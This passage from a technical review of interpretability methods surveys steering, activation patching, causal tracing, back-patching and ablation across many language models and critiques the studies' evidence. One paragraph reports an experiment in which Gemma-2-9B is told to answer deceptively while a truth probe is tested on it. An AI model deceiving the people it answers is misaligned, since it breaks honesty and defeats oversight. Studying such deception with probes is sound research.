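*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) supports the explanation by token position. It steered LLaVA-Next, a model that answers questions about pictures, by adding directions at the positions that hold the image. Steering became less effective at deeper layers. Setting all the image vectors to zero after layer 12 made almost no difference to the coherence of the model's image descriptions, although a coherent description can still be wrong. Directions made from the rows of W_U for object names worked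 no better than random ones. This is unsurprising, because the model doesn't produce its answer at the image positions, so vectors there can affect the answer only through attention.

One could test whether token position is the reason by taking Billa's geography prompts and steering the country's name and the last token separately at each layer. If it is, the effect of steering the country's name should fall at about the depth where the effect of steering the last token rises.

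### Early steering at the last token

Position can't be the whole explanation, because some vectors work best at the last token in early layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which represent a task instead of an answer. To make one for naming capitals, Nadaf averaged the last-token vectors from 15 prompts that included worked examples and subtracted the average from 15 prompts without them. The prompts have different answers, so no single capital stands out in the result.

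Adding the vector to the last token of a prompt without examples made Llama 3.1 8B give the right capital in up to 88% of cases, and layer 4 worked best. Averaged over all prompt templates, the best layer was 6.5 for capitals and 11 for antonyms. When Nadaf applied the final Norm and W_U to function vectors, the top tokens were mostly unrelated fragments. These results make sense if the vector encodes the task and later blocks carry it out, because enough blocks must remain after the layer where the vector is added.

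Nadaf draws the stronger conclusion that steering can succeed even when the logit lens can't decode the answer at any layer. For capitals in Llama, the correct token was among the lens's top ten on at most 5.6% of prompts, and steering raised this to only 7.8% at best. But these figures include the last layer, where the lens reading is the model's own output, so the gap there between steering and the lens can't come from information the lens can't decode. It probably comes from the scoring, since steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, whereas the lens was checked only for the first. The evidence that function vectors work best early does not depend on this comparison.

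The best layer for steering therefore depends on what the vector supplies. A vector that supplies an input must be added before attention copies that input, and one that supplies an instruction must be added before the model carries it out, but one that supplies an answer can be added at the very end.

### The best layers for reading and for steering

Wang and colleagues tested whether the best layer for a probe is also the best for steering. They steered three models that accept text, sound and images, using directions for emotions such as joy and anger.

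| Model | Number of layers | Best for reading | Best for steering | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

Reading peaks at a later layer than steering in the first two models, but at an earlier layer in MiniCPM. It also peaked later than steering for two of Bajwa and Poesio's three behaviours.

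The distance between two peaks exaggerates the difference between the curves if one of them is nearly flat. In Qwen, probe accuracy had reached 95% of its maximum by layer 20, the best layer for steering, so the seven-layer gap between the peaks depends on small later gains in probe accuracy. The two curves are also positively correlated across layers in all three models (0.36 to 0.55). Wang and colleagues had set a correlation below 0.30 in advance as their second criterion for a dissociation, and none of the models met it. But steering at layer 27 fails in Qwen, where the joy direction had an effect of +0.021 and a random direction had an effect of +0.019.

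Wang and colleagues also report that steering in the middle of Qwen was about 26 times as effective as steering at layer 27. However, the middle-layer effect of +0.549 came from editing four layers together, whereas layer 27 was edited alone. Steering at layer 18 alone had an effect of +0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27, but its confidence interval just includes zero.

To explain the pattern, they checked at which layer the emotion's name entered the logit lens's top 50 tokens. In Qwen, this was layer 23, shortly after the best layers for steering. They suggest that steering works while a representation is stable but does not yet determine a specific output word. That can't be a general rule, since Billa changed Gemma's answers at layers 22 to 24 of 26, after the answers had become output-aligned. The results may differ because "November" is one token, so steering along its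 output direction is enough, while a joyful paragraph needs different words at every step, which later blocks have to compute.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a formula, in which the effect of steering at layer l is proportional to

max(0, probe accuracy(l) − θ) × max(0, layers remaining after l − τ)

This formula is at least an attempt to explain depth, based on the idea that steering needs both information to work with and layers in which to use it. θ and τ were chosen separately for each model so that the formula would predict its best layer. The prediction was exact for Qwen and one layer off for Phi-4, but this is weak support because two numbers were adjusted to make each prediction. For MiniCPM, the formula predicted layer 10 instead of 19. This failure may also be weak evidence, because steering MiniCPM towards joy at four layers had no detectable effect (+0.022), so the position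 of its peak is uncertain.

Two diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once over several rounds, also differ in where steering works best. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), probes on MDLM did best at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In SEDD, steering was much stronger at layers 8 to 10 than at layers 5 to 7, and probes did best at the same layers as steering. The paper attributes this difference to the models' training objectives, which is possible, but a comparison of two models can't rule out other causes.

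Even within one model, the best layer for steering is an average over prompts. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs a small model with four possible inputs, two of which are best steered at layer 1 and two at layer 2. Steering an input at the wrong layer pushes the output away from the target.

Early steering can also fail because its effect fades. *Stories in Space* (2026) added a probe's weights at a single layer and found no change in behaviour. Probes could detect the edit for only a few layers afterwards, whereas an edit over a range of layers lasted to the output. The paper suggests that the model may repair itself. Blocks only add to the residual stream, so the vector doesn't decay on its own. Later blocks may have written something that opposed it, or their other output may have become so large that the edit no longer mattered. Later probes may also have used a different direction.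 Measuring what each later block wrote along the added direction would distinguish the first possibility from the other two.

### When a probe's direction does not drive behaviour

Choosing a better layer will not help if the model does not use the direction. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separates paper gains and losses from realized ones, a difference that affects how much risk people take. A direction from layer 18 separated new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change how much the model bet. The average bet rose by about 7 Swiss francs at a strength of +50 and by about 12 at −50, so reversing the direction did not reverse the effect. The median change was zero at every strength.

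This experiment edited only the last token, at one layer. Given the results for calendar arithmetic, the same edit would be worth trying in earlier layers, at the words that indicate whether the money has changed hands.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a direction that does affect behaviour. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct true and false statements, told it to answer deceptively, and used a known truth probe at layer 20. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped the model's answer between "True" and "False" on 18% of statements.

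They then broke the layer's vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features once by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how much a small change in each would move the gap between the logits for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

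Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both rankings changed 12% of the answers. Removing the 16 that lined up best with the probe changed 6%, even though it removed more than twice as much of the vector's length and shifted the probe's reading further. Removing random features changed about 1%. On statements that Tiwari and colleagues did not use to rank the features, the difference was smaller. Removing shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5%.

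The first ranking goes wrong partly because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature can point exactly along the probe's direction but hardly ever appear in the stream, and then removing it does nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by both alignment and activity, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as deleting the whole direction did. Ranking features by the model's own sensitivity alone worked no better than the probe's ranking, and the top features changed only 5.4% of answers.

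## Swapping activations between runs

Steering adds a vector that the experimenter built from averages, so a failure may only mean that the vector was poor. Activation patching instead uses vectors that the model produced on another prompt. It distinguished the toy networks Read, Fetch and Unmask, but swaps in language models are harder to interpret because the results depend on how the prompts differ, how much the experimenter swaps at once and which score they use.

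### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure with two prompts about landmarks:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with the saved one.

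Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of the swap is then

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

This value is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer. Repeating the third run for every layer gives a layer curve.

The meaning of this curve depends on what the experimenter moves. The whole residual stream vector at the last position includes everything that earlier blocks wrote there. Its effect therefore rises at the depth where the relevant information arrives, and it has to reach 1 at the final layer. The output of a single feed-forward part has a large effect only if that part contributes something itself. The first kind of curve is about when information arrives at a position, and the second is about which components supply it. (A finer version, path patching, changes only what one component passes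 to another.)

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the prompt: replacing the subject with a similar one, as above, and keeping the prompt but adding strong random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, they restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replaced subjects. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects.

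Noise may damage the model's internal mechanisms as well as remove information. The evidence comes from GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output, and on normal prompts they give it an average attention weight of 0.58. After a replacement that reverses the roles of the two names, the heads attend to the other name in the same way. After noise, they divide their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that guide them recovers the whole logit difference after the replacement (1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

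Results also depend on the choice of score, and many studies measure the probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference. Suppose only "Paris" and "Rome" are possible and the corrupted run has a logit difference of −4, so "Paris" has a probability of 0.02. A component that raises the difference by 2 lifts the probability to 0.12, and two such components lift it to 0.50. Their joint effect on probability is more than twice the sum of their separate effects, even though their effects on the logit difference add up exactly.

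This helps explain why restoring several layers together gives sharper peaks. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts with noise and scored the effect by probability, the peak effect of restoring a group of layers was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects, and single layers had only a weak peak. Across scores and ways of corrupting the prompt, the group's effect typically exceeded that sum by at least 20%, so the layers probably also interact. A peak at layer 16 in such a curve therefore comes from restoring a group of layers.

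Using probability as the measure can also make it hard to detect components that work against the right answer. In the corrupted runs on the John and Mary sentences, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than that. Measuring probability identified only one of the two heads known to suppress the right name, while measuring the logit difference identified both.

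### Causal tracing and editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues made the version with noise well known when they introduced it in 2022 as causal tracing. They used it to find where GPT models recall facts and concluded that recall depends mostly on feed-forward parts in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Their editing method, ROME, therefore changes a fact by altering one feed-forward matrix in such a layer.

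Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between the two steps. For one prompt about the Space Needle, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and adding noise to the subject reduced this to 0.001. The tracing effect at a layer is the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring the clean activations around that layer. Hase and colleagues measured this effect for 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They then used ROME at different layers to replace each fact with a false one, and measured the false answer's gain in probability as a share of the largest possible gain.

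A layer's tracing effect was a poor predictor of editing success, although the two should be correlated if tracing finds where a fact is stored. At layer 6, ROME's default, their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The layer number alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor normally make their edits, but editing those facts within that range still worked.

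These percentages overstate the case a little, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance must therefore lie between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

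Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit at layer 6 isn't evidence that layer 6 normally supplies the fact, and tracing and editing provide evidence about different things. They still credit tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, which is a finding about token position more than layer depth.

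### What reaches a position, and when

Swaps are more informative about depth when the two prompts differ in more than one respect, because the answer then shows which parts of the information have arrived by the swapped layer. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used pairs of translation prompts in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. After some worked examples, one prompt asks Llama 2 7B to translate a word such as "book" from German into Italian, and the other asks it to translate a word such as "lemon" from French into Chinese. For 200 such pairs, the researchers moved the residual stream vector at the last token from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time in the 32-layer model.

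| Layer of the swap | Most likely answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "book" in Italian |

A vector from the layers in the middle row already determines that the answer should be in Italian, but not which word it should be. Later attention can therefore still retrieve "lemon" from the second prompt. Neither a logit lens nor a probe could show this, because no run on an ordinary prompt combines the Italian instruction with the French word.

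In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues replaced the vectors at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer up to the last one. The model output "book" in Chinese if the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier. This agrees with the first experiment, because it means that information about the word finishes moving to the last position at about that layer.

They also replaced these vectors with an average over five prompts that had the same concept in different languages. This made the right translation more likely, both in this model and in five others. If the model stored concepts in a separate form for each language, the average should have been a useless mixture, so Dumas and colleagues conclude that the concept is independent of language. However, one of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, so some of the gain could come from copying the Chinese word.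 Repeating the test without Chinese as an input language would be an easy way to check this.

The order of the two steps is still unexplained. The prompt contains both the language and the word, so it isn't obvious that the model must choose Italian before finding "book". Perhaps the model has to infer from the examples, at the last position, that the task is translation before it can look for the right word, but the experiment doesn't test this.

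Gupta and colleagues used a similar swap to check their claim that models first gather the possible answers and then choose among them. They took the vector at the answer position from a sentiment prompt, with the options "positive" and "negative", and put it into a multiple-choice question with options A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when the swap was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a later one.

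The tuned lens predicted the depth of this change in three of the four models. It failed in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" stayed among the top-ranked tokens even though it wasn't an option, which delayed the predicted change. The swap supports the first half of the claim because it shows when the set of options becomes fixed at that position. It gives little evidence about when the model selects one of those options, since the score records only which set the answer belongs to. Swapping between two multiple-choice questions with different correct letters would test that directly.

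*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a study of image models that count objects, has the clearest case of information reaching the output position before it has any effect there. The model has 12 layers and reads the count from a summary token at the end. By the middle layers, a probe on this token gave the right count more than 90% of the time. But swapping the token's vector between images changed the prediction only when the swap was made in the final layers. The paper suggests that attention keeps writing information from the objects' positions to the summary token, so a swapped vector soon receives the original count again. For a similar reason, a swap did not change the output of the toy network Fetch.

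The mismatch is reversed at the positions of the objects themselves, where probes did poorly at reading the count but swapping vectors changed the model's answer. The experimenters made a copy of a two-shape image with one shape removed. When they moved the remaining shape's middle-layer vector from the original image to the copy, the model counted two, although that shape looks the same in both. The vector must therefore carry information about the rest of the image. The probes had a harder task, because they had to choose among ten counts, whereas the swap only had to move the prediction from one to two. When the original image had three shapes, moving one vector into an image with a single shape raised the count to two but never to three. The vectors may hold a rough signal that there are more objects, which would be enough to change the prediction but not to identify the number.

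### Two facts in sequence

Dependent steps are most likely to explain depth when a question needs two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model could first find John Lennon, the *bridge entity*, and then Yoko Ono.

To see when each name appears, researchers have mostly used a method from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). It copies a vector into a different prompt that leads the model to describe it. The prompt might list three names with short descriptions and end in a placeholder "x". The experimenter overwrites the vector for "x" at some layer with the copied vector and lets the model continue. When the vector came from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B described a country in the United Kingdom for layers 1 and 2, a royal title for layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself for layer 6.

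The logit lens is the special case of Patchscopes that puts the vector into the last layer unchanged. Patchscopes can use any layer, so the vector may pass through many more blocks before the model produces text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that these blocks can add information, so the description may include information that wasn't in the vector. Billa's correction network had the same problem, because it could compute an answer instead of reading one.

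In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) applied the method to six models. They removed questions that a model could answer without the subject ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They then compared questions that the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite answering correctly about each fact separately. The bridge entity usually appeared in early layers at the last token of the subject ("Imagine"), and the final answer appeared in later layers at the last token of the prompt. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer at layer 13.5.

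Biran and colleagues infer that failures happen when the model finds the bridge entity too late. By then, the signal may have passed the layers that store the second fact, and a transformer can't go back to them. To test this, they introduced *back-patching*. They save the vector at a source layer, run the same prompt again and put the vector into the same position at an earlier target layer:

h_target ← h_source, where source > target

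The model then continues as normal, so the vector passes through the layers in between a second time. A question counts as fixed if any pair of source and target layers leads to the right answer.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity appears: questions answered correctly | Bridge entity appears: questions answered wrongly | Wrong answers fixed at the subject | Wrong answers fixed at the last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
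| Llama 2 7B | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | layer 7.7 | layer 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | layer 27.1 | layer 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | layer 5.4 | layer 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | layer 5.0 | layer 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

These rates are impressive for a method that adds no information from outside the prompt. Back-patching also comes close to testing why a step fails at a certain depth, because it changes which layer receives a vector without changing the weights. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, a 2026 paper on models that run the same layers several times, cites work in which multi-hop answers improved when lower layers could attend to higher ones.

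The success criterion is generous, however. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of source and target layers, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. With so many attempts, some changes might produce the right answer just by disrupting a wrong one, especially if the right answer was already a close second. The number of pairs can't fully explain the success rate, since Llama 2 13B has more pairs than Llama 2 7B but a lower rate. Also, at the last token, the best sources were upper layers and the best targets were lower ones, as the account predicts. Inserting equally large random changes at the same layers would show how much of the success rate is due to chance.

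The evidence that the bridge entity appears too late is weaker. It appeared later for wrongly answered questions than for correctly answered ones in four models but earlier in the other two, and most of the differences are small. In Pythia 6.9B, it appeared no later for wrongly answered questions, yet back-patching at the subject corrected more answers than in any other model. A defender of the explanation could reply that "too late" means after the layers that hold the second fact, regardless of when the entity appears for other questions.

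Biran and colleagues also report that when the model answers incorrectly, information tends to leave the subject's position too early. They measured this partly by blocking attention from the subject to the last token in seven neighbouring layers. For correctly answered questions, they counted a block as having an effect only if the model lost the right answer. For incorrectly answered questions, they counted any change in the generated text. This looser criterion alone could make the transfer seem earlier.

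Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already corrected some failures on two-step questions by swapping activations. They took the vector at the end of a phrase such as "the company that created Visual Basic" and put it where a name would go in the second part of the question. Vicuna 13B then answered 50% of 46 questions correctly, compared with 19.57% without the swap. This result also counts the best of many layer pairs, and the experimenter must know where each part of the question begins.

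### Answers that appear before the bridge

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) extended the measurements to questions with three and four facts. If the model finds each entity from the one before, the first bridge entity should appear in an earlier layer than the final answer. The paper used Patchscopes on questions that the models answered correctly both as a whole and in parts. The table gives the average layer at which the first bridge entity first appeared at the subject, and the average layer at which the final answer first appeared at the last token.

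| Model | Facts needed | Questions | First bridge entity | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

In Llama 3, the answer to a question that requires four facts appeared in an earlier layer than the first of the three entities that should lead to it. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They propose that the feed-forward parts of early layers recall many related entities at once, some of them directly from the wording at the end of the question. They suggest that attention in later layers then selects the answer. On this view, a chain of steps is only the most likely of several routes to the answer.

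Only one row of the table shows the inversion, and the averages behind it are noisy. An entity counts as present at a layer if it turns up in any of the generated texts, and the first such layer goes into the average. A single lucky hit in an early layer can therefore set the value for a question. In the setup that Liu and colleagues took from Biran and colleagues, a vector goes into each of the 32 layers and the model generates three texts each time, which makes 96 texts per source layer. Suppose that a common name, such as that of a country, turns up by accident in one text in 500. The chance of at least one hit is then

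1 − 0.998^96 ≈ 0.17

for each source layer, and the first accidental hit comes on average at about the sixth layer. That is close to both figures for four-fact questions. If final answers are more often common names than first bridge entities are, accidents alone could reverse the order.

Liu and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the analysis with only the 10% of texts most similar to the question. When they ranked all texts together, the averages became 5.93 for the bridge entity and 5.76 for the answer, so the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17. When they ranked the texts separately for each question, the gap was 0.78. The bridge entity's average remained higher both times, but a gap of 0.17 layers is very weak evidence about order.

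A count of individual questions is more convincing than the averages because it compares the two entities within the same question. The two averages may cover different questions, since an entity that never appears has no first layer. In Llama 3, both entities appeared for 116 of the four-fact questions, and the answer came first in 69.8% of these (95% confidence interval 61.0 to 77.4%), compared with 46.0% for three facts and 37.2% for two. This increase with the number of facts is unlikely to come from a few extreme cases. But accidental hits affect individual questions too, and the answer came first in more than a third of the two-fact questions, although on average it first appeared more than five layers after the other entity.

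Even a real inversion wouldn't show that the model uses the early answer. Liu and colleagues tested this by taking activations from a run with noise on the subject and putting them into a clean run. In GPT-J, swaps in early layers did more damage at the last few tokens than at the subject, while in Llama 3 they did much less damage at the last few tokens than at the subject. Llama 3 has the clearest inversion, but early activations at the end of the prompt matter less in it, so the answer may be decodable there without the model using it.

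Liu and colleagues also reinterpret back-patching. In their view, a later vector helps because it makes early layers more likely to recall the answer, and it doesn't have to carry a bridge entity that arrived too late. Both accounts predict that late vectors should help in early layers, so success rates can't distinguish them. A more specific test might be to replace the vector at "Imagine" with the vector for a song by another performer, one layer at a time, and see when the answer stops changing to that performer's spouse. If the model follows the chain, the swap should keep changing the answer until the last position has read the bridge entity in the middle layers. If the model mostly recalls the answer directly from the wording, the swap should lose most of its effect much earlier.

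The step-by-step account is currently the better one for two-fact questions, because both studies find the expected order on average and Biran and colleagues excluded questions with obvious shortcuts. For longer chains, the evidence does not establish either account. The step-by-step account explains why the second lookup can't come before the first, but not why the first takes until layer 9 in Llama 3 when the name of the song is available from the start.

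### Swapping part of a vector

These experiments all move whole vectors or whole component outputs, which carry many kinds of information. To move a single variable, an experimenter has to find the part of the vector that holds it, which is rarely a single number.

Suppose two numbers in the stream, p and q, store one variable as p + q and another as p − q. In the base run (p, q) is (3, 1), so the variables are 4 and 2. In the source run it is (−1, −1), so the variables are −2 and 0. Copying only p from the source run into the base run gives (−1, 1), which changes the variables to 0 and −2, corrupting both. To copy only the first variable, the experimenter has to change (p, q) to (0, −2), which gives −2 and 2.

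*Distributed alignment search* learns how to make such swaps. It multiplies the vector by a rotation matrix R, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs and rotates the result back:

h_new = R⁻¹(unswapped part of R·h_base + swapped part of R·h_source)

Training adjusts R until the network's answers after the swap match those of a chosen algorithm after the corresponding swap. The score is again interchange intervention accuracy.

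In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made the method practical for large models by also learning how many coordinates to swap. They gave Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, a price range and an amount, and instructed it to say yes only if the amount was within the range. It was right 85% of the time. They then compared the model with four algorithms that solve the task. The two that check the amount against one or both limits separately matched the model's behaviour at least as often as the model solved the task. The other two, which use the midpoint of the range or treat the range as a single unit, had scores that peaked at about 0.72, compared with roughly 0.60 for a random rotation.

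The method can therefore rule out plausible algorithms, and running it at different layers and tokens shows where a variable is available for the model to use. But it assumes that a variable occupies a fixed set of directions. If a network stores the variable in a nonlinear form, R can't isolate it. An obvious remedy is to replace R with a more flexible map that can still be inverted.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test becomes uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily flexible. Under fairly weak assumptions, some map will then pass the test for any network and any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. Roughly, if different prompts always produce different vectors, the map can recover the prompt from the vector and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can return a vector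 that makes the remaining layers give the answer the algorithm requires, provided that some vector leads to each answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce different vectors for different prompts and be able to give every answer.

The experiments are consistent with the proof. With a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the John and Mary task in untrained language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task.

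In the task with two pairs of shapes, earlier work with rotations had found that the first layer of a small network was easier to match to the algorithm than later ones. Sutter and colleagues found that this difference disappeared with more flexible maps. A curve of swap scores across layers therefore depends on the map as well as the network, just as a curve of probe accuracy depends on the probe.

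The proof does not apply if the map is restricted to rotations, but that restriction assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions. Even a rotation for Alpaca has 16.8 million adjustable numbers. Wu and colleagues included a random rotation for comparison, which shows what an untrained map would score. Training a rotation on a network with random weights would be more informative, because it would show how much of the score comes from training the map. Sutter and colleagues also found that the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as Pythia models learned. The simplicity of the map a layer needs may therefore be better evidence of what the network has learned than the existence of a perfect map.

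## Removing layers, components and directions

Ablation needs only one prompt, whereas swapping activations also requires a second prompt that differs from the first in the right way. The experimenter removes a layer, a component or a direction, runs the prompt again and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the removed part was necessary for that answer. If the answer stays the same, the part may not have contributed to it, or the rest of the network may have compensated for the removal.

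### What replaces the missing part

Later blocks always receive some vector, so removing a component means replacing its output with another vector. *Zero ablation* replaces it with zeros, *mean ablation* with the component's average output over many prompts, and *resample ablation* with the component's output on another prompt, often a random one.

The choice can change the conclusion, as the toy networks show. Layer 4 writes the city in Read and Fetch, but in Unmask it only lowers the score for "the", by the same amount on every prompt. Replacing its output on the Colosseum prompt gives these answers:

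| Network | Zeros | Average over both prompts | Output from the Louvre prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read | "the" | "the" | "Paris" |
| Fetch | "the" | "the" | "Paris" |
| Unmask | "the" | "Rome" | "Rome" |

Zero, mean and resample ablation all fail to distinguish Read from Fetch. Zero ablation shows that all three networks need layer 4. Mean ablation preserves what a component does on every prompt, so it tests only whether the answer depends on something the component does for the current prompt. Resample ablation also supplies wrong information, so it can produce a wrong answer as well as remove the right one.

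*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses of one intervention. The data determine the dose for zero and mean ablation, while resampling should give the dose found in the prompt that supplies the replacement activation.

Skipping a whole layer is zero ablation of everything in its block, so that h_l = h_(l−1). Removing a direction is more selective. If u is a vector of length 1, the edit is

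h_l ← h_l − (h_l · u) u

This deletes everything along u at layer l, whichever components wrote it. It doesn't stop later blocks from writing along u again.

### Deleting and swapping whole layers

In an early test of this kind, Belrose and colleagues deleted one layer at a time and found that only the first was crucial, while deleting any other made the model's predictions very slightly worse. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, repeated the test on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and also tried swapping two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust.

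The first layer was again the exception. Without it, the models spread their predictions over a great many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 is more robust because its layers are smaller and it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

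We can't infer much about particular answers from these averages. If one token in a thousand depends on a fact that layer 15 supplies, deleting that layer could make the model get all of those tokens wrong while lowering overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The effect of removing layers also depends on the task. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers barely changed its score on a broad multiple-choice test but made it worse at mathematics.

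Swapping two adjacent blocks is more informative about depth than deleting one. If block 15 depended on block 14's output, running block 15 first should disrupt block 15's computation. Lad and colleagues found that swapping did less damage than deleting in the middle layers, so much of what these blocks do can happen one layer earlier or later.

This may not hold in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine between the two contributions was about −0.2, so if they are equally long, the second removes a fifth of the first. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so the next layer responds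 to what it receives.

GPT-2 showed no such cancellation, and Patrawala and colleagues did not test Pythia. The layer swaps by Lad and colleagues therefore leave out the model families where the order of neighbouring layers seems most likely to matter.

### Four proposed stages

From the deletions and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages.

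| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer ruins the predictions, and early heads attend more to the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up information about the context | Logit lens readings barely approach the final prediction, although other studies found that probes improve and interventions work well here |
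| Prediction ensembling | Turns this information into candidate next tokens | From about the midpoint, "prediction neurons" appear and the readings approach the final prediction |
| Residual sharpening | Clears away leftover information and adjusts confidence | "Suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons, and feed-forward outputs are at their largest |

A prediction neuron is one whose output vector, multiplied by W_U, strongly raises the logits of a few tokens. A suppression neuron is one whose output vector strongly lowers the logits of a few. Prediction neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the network. Lad and colleagues use the word "ensembling" because many neurons seem to contribute to predicting the same token, which would explain why removing one layer does so little harm. In a test on words ending in "-ing", a probe on several such neurons predicted the ending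 better than a probe on any single neuron.

The third stage concerns output alignment and offers part of an explanation. If few neurons in the first half of a network have output vectors that favour particular tokens, the feed-forward layers there can do little to write an answer in a form that W_U can decode. But the evidence is a correlation across layers. Deleting the prediction neurons and applying the logit lens again would test whether they cause the change in alignment. Even a positive result would not explain why training put them in the second half.

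Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and that some kinds of token may be processed differently. Csordás and colleagues question the evidence for the first stage, because a fall in attention to the previous five tokens could mean that later heads draw on a wider range of tokens.

### What later layers do when one is missing

Csordás and colleagues skipped layers to see how this affects both the rest of the computation and the prediction. Most of their experiments used the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. They also tested smaller Llama models and Qwen 3.

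They first compared the length of each layer's contribution with the length of the stream it is added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, fell sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. It fell partly because the stream grows as layers add to it, so a later layer has to write a longer vector to turn the stream by the same angle. Training could compensate with larger weights, but most models are trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights.

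They then skipped each layer s in turn. Write c_l for what a later layer l normally adds and c′_l for what it adds when s is missing. The effect of s on l is

‖c_l − c′_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

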